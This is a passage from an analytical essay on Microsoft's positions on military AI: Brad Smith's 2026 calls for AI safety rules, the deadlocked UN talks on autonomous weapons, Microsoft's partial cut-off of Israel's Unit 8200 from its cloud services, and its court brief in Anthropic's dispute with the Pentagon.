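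Smith again called for an emergency brake in October 2026, when he argued for global AI safety rules on a BBC podcast. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," he said, as quoted in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted the brake on any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, both at the company running the model and in the cloud it runs on. He also wanted companies to be legally required to report incidents, so that victims learn when an AI agent has broken into their systems. Above all, he wanted government evaluators to approve the most advanced models before release. He thought voluntary pledges were no longer enough, and he wanted Britain to lead because of the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

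Smith's 2026 call is best understood as a proposal for civilian AI. None of the three measures, as Constantin reports them, mentions armed forces, and Smith compared AI with milk, washing machines and passenger aircraft, all civilian products. Read literally, a brake on "autonomous devices" would cover an armed drone, but the measures would need rewriting for military use. Unchanged, they would require an army to let its supplier switch off its weapons during a battle, which is close to what Smith said in 2018 that China feared from American AI. They would also require an army to tell an enemy that one of its AI agents had broken into the enemy's network, which no army would do. The call is far more detailed than anything Smith has proposed for weapons.

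### The UN talks in late 2026

The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement under which states have restricted landmines and banned blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2026 they held a review conference in Geneva to decide, among other things, whether to start negotiating rules. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a statement from Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty.

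But that majority was not enough, because the convention works by consensus. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference instead told members to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold points out that this instrument has no clear content or settled legal status, so opponents can dispute at a later meeting whether it should be binding.

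Løvold's headline blames the United States as well as Russia, which is awkward for Smith. In 2018 he justified selling to the US military partly by arguing that a supplier can influence the rules. By 2026 the US government was helping to delay the kind of agreement he had called for.

In their book, Smith and Browne favour "coalitions of the willing", in which the countries that can agree go first and try to win over others later. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, when they left the consensus forum and wrote their own treaty without the United States, Russia or China. The 98 states could get around the deadlock on autonomous weapons in the same way. Microsoft would then have to decide whether to back a treaty that its own government rejects.

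Smith did not name a draft treaty in his 2019 call or in his 2023 and 2026 remarks, and there is no sign that Microsoft has endorsed one. It is therefore unclear whether the company wants to ban all machines that choose human targets or to allow supervised ones.

### Who gains from delay

Smith told Kliment in 2019 that the worst response to these problems would be to spend ten years learning more about them. Seven years later the negotiations have not begun, and the delay has not hurt Microsoft. A supplier that asks for a treaty but sets no limits of its own can keep selling until there is one, and meanwhile it benefits from having asked. Smith told the Senate that when Microsoft promised to give the military its best technology and also speak up for AI ethics, its employees almost uniformly approved: "They applaud. Literally." He added that this helped the company recruit engineers for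 the Army's headset. This objection concerns Microsoft's incentives, so it holds even if Smith is sincere and the company has never tried to slow the talks.

The best reply is that only states can bind every supplier. If Microsoft refused to work on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could hire a competitor, and Russian and Chinese manufacturers would carry on as before. Smith and Browne write that no major industry has fully regulated itself in the three centuries since the Industrial Revolution began. Smith also wrote, in a passage on facial recognition quoted by Cosson (2019) in *Tool Without A Handle*, that it seemed "undemocratic to want tech companies to police the government". He acted on this view in 2018, when employees wanted Microsoft to stop serving the US border agency over the separation of migrant families. American University's *Tools and Weapons* recounts that he and the other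 executives refused.

This reply shows why the world needs a treaty, but not why Microsoft should wait for one before limiting itself. The company did not wait for a law on facial recognition. Cosson notes that it published principles in December 2018 both as a proposal for legislators and as guidance for its own operations, and that a year later no law seemed likely to follow. Smith also made his 2017 pledge without waiting for a treaty. In a passage of his book quoted by AI and Faith, he acknowledged that companies keep their own ethical duties even where governments have to lead.

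Microsoft could have made an equally narrow promise about weapons, such as not building software to select and attack people without a human decision. That promise would not have affected its cloud, office software or headset contracts, but it would have made an exception to Smith's "full stop" commitment of December 2018 to give the military all of Microsoft's technology.

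## Two tests: the Israeli military in 2025 and the Pentagon in 2026

Microsoft had made no public promise about weapons, but its terms of service restricted how customers could use its products. In September 2025 the company relied on those terms to cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its cloud and AI services. In March 2026 it supported the AI company Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military AI. Seven weeks later the Pentagon announced an agreement to put Microsoft's AI on its classified networks.

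### The first review in Israel

In early 2025 the Associated Press (AP) and The Guardian reported that the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, had risen sharply during the war in Gaza. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, AP found that the military compiled intercepted calls and messages on Azure, translated them and checked them against its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes.

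On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers, who read documents and interviewed dozens of employees, found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

Microsoft said those terms require customers to keep human oversight of AI and forbid any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people in a way the law prohibits. This wording is hard to apply to a military customer. If it forbids all harm, no army could use Azure to plan an attack. If it forbids only unlawful harm, Microsoft would have to judge whether an attack was legal to tell whether the customer had broken the rule. The company did not explain which it meant.

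Microsoft also acknowledged that it cannot see software that customers run on their own servers, or the cloud services that the ministry bought from other providers. The finding of no evidence therefore covered only part of the ministry's computing. Microsoft did show that it could judge military requests individually. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave Israel emergency help in rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

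### The Guardian's report on stored phone calls

On 6 August The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and in Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander met Satya Nadella in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but it aimed to store "a million calls an hour" on Azure.

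By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's recordings had helped officers plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

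Microsoft replied that it had not known of the surveillance, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft soon found in its own records.

### How Microsoft enforced its terms

On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and confirmed that its standard terms prohibit the use The Guardian had described. On 25 September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit in the Israeli defence ministry. He did not name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200.

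Smith based the review on two principles: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not read customers' content in such investigations. He said the company had applied the first principle in every country for more than two decades. Because of the second, the reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. This evidence supported "elements of" The Guardian's report.

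A cloud provider can see how much storage a customer uses and where, without looking at what is stored. These records can support an allegation but would seldom prompt one, because a large archive of intercepted calls may look like any other large account. Smith thanked The Guardian for this reason, writing that its sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

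Privacy only partly explains why the first review found nothing. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), reported that Microsoft's staff in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, appeared to understand the military purpose of the data. IHRB concluded that the best-informed employees had been the least forthcoming, which helped Microsoft pass the review. The Israeli subsidiary's general manager and other senior staff have since left, and the subsidiary now answers to Microsoft France. IHRB adds that keeping the data in Europe exposed Microsoft to EU law, so the company had a legal reason to act as well as the principle Smith cited.

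Smith defended the decision by telling employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, chooses what to sell. This position differs from Nadella's 2019 commitment to supply elected governments, since Israel's government is elected.

The principle Smith applied covers mass surveillance but does not address killing. He did not say whether the Israeli military had used Azure to choose targets, and he did not withdraw the May finding on harm. An army that used Azure to plan airstrikes with data about a few known suspects would not break the rule against mass surveillance, although it might break the vaguer rule against harm.

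### What the cut-off left in place

Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after protests over Gaza, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said it affected only a few services to one unit and left most of the military's contract intact. Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another of its hundreds of Azure subscriptions.

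Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings before it lost access to Microsoft's services. Sources told The Guardian that as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls had left the Dutch data centre within days of the August report, and that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. Amazon did not comment. Israeli officials said that the unit had backed up its data before losing access and that the military's operations had not suffered. There is no evidence that the surveillance stopped when Microsoft ended its part in it.

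Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, still thought a company's power to cut off a state's service was important, because courts tend to defer to security agencies. He cautioned that if Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, the same objection could apply to Word or Windows. He also thought security agencies may stop relying on companies that often cut them off, which would reduce those companies' leverage.

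In October 2025, human rights groups wrote to Microsoft asking it to go further and suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes the letter. That December, a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft detects customers' misuse of its products won 26.34% of the shareholder vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*.

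Microsoft gave its fullest reply in June 2026, in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, and it acknowledged reports that the data would move to a competitor. The company confirmed that it still sells the ministry software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services, including translation, and that it helps Israel defend its networks. Microsoft maintains that the ministry is an ordinary commercial customer under the same rules as everyone else.

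Microsoft also announced five changes:

- closer human rights checks before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its acceptable-use and national security policies, and of how they apply when a project or the political situation changes;
- more guidance for employees on what its rules mean in practice;
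- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish.

The review of clearances matters because an employee with another state's clearance may know things they cannot lawfully tell headquarters. The reporting channel could alert Microsoft to a problem before a newspaper reports it. But both depend on someone who knows what the customer is doing and is willing and free to say so, and none of the five changes gives Microsoft a new way to check for itself. Microsoft did not say how many subscriptions it had disabled. Nor did it promise to examine all its existing Israeli contracts, which Amnesty International had asked it to do.

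### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, which was at first the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon began requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI, with no restrictions beyond the law. Anthropic refused to authorise Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from covered defence contracts.

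The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides disagreed about whether a contract should say so, and therefore whether a supplier may hold the military to such a promise. Lawfare reported that the government also argued it could not trust Anthropic, because hidden restrictions in Claude might endanger troops and civilians. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

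### What Microsoft asked the court to do

The next day Microsoft (2026) filed a brief in the San Francisco case, asking Judge Rita Lin to suspend the designation temporarily for existing contracts. Microsoft disclosed that it had a close business relationship with Anthropic and had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the Pentagon and other customers.

Most of Microsoft's argument concerns cost and disruption. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but its contractors no time. Microsoft said it would have to find every affected product, rebuild some of them and perhaps renegotiate contracts, which "could potentially hamper U.S. warfighters at a critical point in time". It added that the statute applies only to adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and that the government had never publicly used it against an American company. Microsoft gave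 most weight to the chance of a negotiated settlement, and cited the deal that OpenAI had just made with the Pentagon.

Posner (2026), in *Microsoft's Anthropic Brief Is About More Than AI*, saw the brief as a defence of democracy, in which a government cannot brand a company a threat for raising concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. That reading is generous, because Microsoft did not argue that Anthropic had a right to insist on its limits or that the Pentagon had punished the company for speaking out. Microsoft came closest to Posner's view when it warned that officials might use these designations "as an expansive tool in response to contract disputes".

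Microsoft stated its limits twice, in slightly different words. In the introduction, it opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or in ways that would let "autonomous machines" independently start a war. Near the end, it wrote that American AI should not be used for such surveillance or to "start a war without human control". The earlier wording is a little broader because it also covers creating a situation in which machines could start a war, for instance by connecting missiles to an automated warning system.

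In both versions, Microsoft asked for less than Anthropic did. Anthropic had refused fully autonomous weapons, while Microsoft's wording would allow a drone to choose its own human targets once a war had begun. The word "domestic" also makes the surveillance limit narrower than the principle Smith had announced six months earlier, which protected civilians in every country. A US agency that stored the phone calls of an entire foreign population would violate Smith's principle but not the limit in the brief. Microsoft presented both limits as views the government already shared, which made sense for a company urging negotiation but meant that it wasn't asking the Pentagon to concede anything.

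A few days before the filing, Smith discussed military AI with a group of international journalists. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Brad Smith (Microsoft): 'Ai is the new electricity'*, he said the military is one of the areas that raise the most complex questions, and that asking where AI should not be used matters even more than asking where it should. The newspaper reported that Microsoft relies on its published principles as guard rails, but did not report that Smith ruled out any military use.

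Judge Lin blocked the designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Anthropic has done worse in Washington, where it is challenging the designation under the other statute. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court there ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, which can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

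### The agreements of 1 May 2026

While the litigation continued, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic's competitors. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including Microsoft, that will deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon wants the technology for warfighting, intelligence and administration.

The New York Times, in a report the Miami Herald carried as *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, described the standard as "any lawful use", which Anthropic had resisted. This may mean the same thing as the Pentagon's phrase, but the Pentagon's announcement does not use the newspaper's wording or define its own. The contracts are secret. People briefed on the negotiations told the newspaper that at least some companies had obtained safeguards similar to those Anthropic wanted, but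 the report does not name the companies. Microsoft does not appear to have published its terms or commented on them.

OpenAI has published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" but also sets red lines, and OpenAI says it will run its own automated checks to verify that the military respects them. Microsoft's agreement could contain similar limits or none, so the "all lawful purposes" standard alone doesn't show how much it restricts the military. The Times also thought the deals with cloud companies less significant than those with the companies that make the models, because the model makers' contracts will determine how the military uses AI to fight.

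If Microsoft has no additional limits, only the law restricts how militaries use its technology, and no treaty bans autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo had apparently dropped a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Smith had relied on similar language in his 2021 Senate testimony. A supplier that requires only lawful use could therefore support the machines that, in 2019, he wanted governments to ban.

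### Whether the two limits bind Microsoft

The brief gives Microsoft's opinion on how people should use AI but does not commit the company to anything, including refusing a sale. Microsoft could supply a system that breached either limit without breaking a promise to the court.

The surveillance limit has firmer support elsewhere. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith said the company applies that rule in every country. Microsoft seems to accept that this includes the United States. When employees raised concerns that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was misusing Microsoft's cloud, the company replied that it did "not believe" the agency was using the cloud for mass surveillance, according to a 2026 shareholder proposal published by IPJC, a social justice centre in Seattle. It did not claim that the rule exempted US agencies. Whether the standard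 terms apply on the Pentagon's classified networks is unknown. Microsoft says it occasionally provides access beyond its standard agreements, and a contract that allowed every lawful use would override any term stricter than the law.

The limit on starting a war has no comparable support. Microsoft's published descriptions of its terms mention human oversight in general, but not war or weapons.

Even a binding limit would be hard to enforce. In the Israeli case, Microsoft learned of the misuse from leaks and confirmed part of it from business records. It chose not to look at the customer's content, whereas OpenAI says its automated checks will let it verify compliance independently. Microsoft would also have more to lose in a dispute with the Pentagon. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security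 work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Microsoft has already switched off a military customer's services over its terms. If it did the same to the Pentagon, the government could use that ruling to justify blacklisting Microsoft too.
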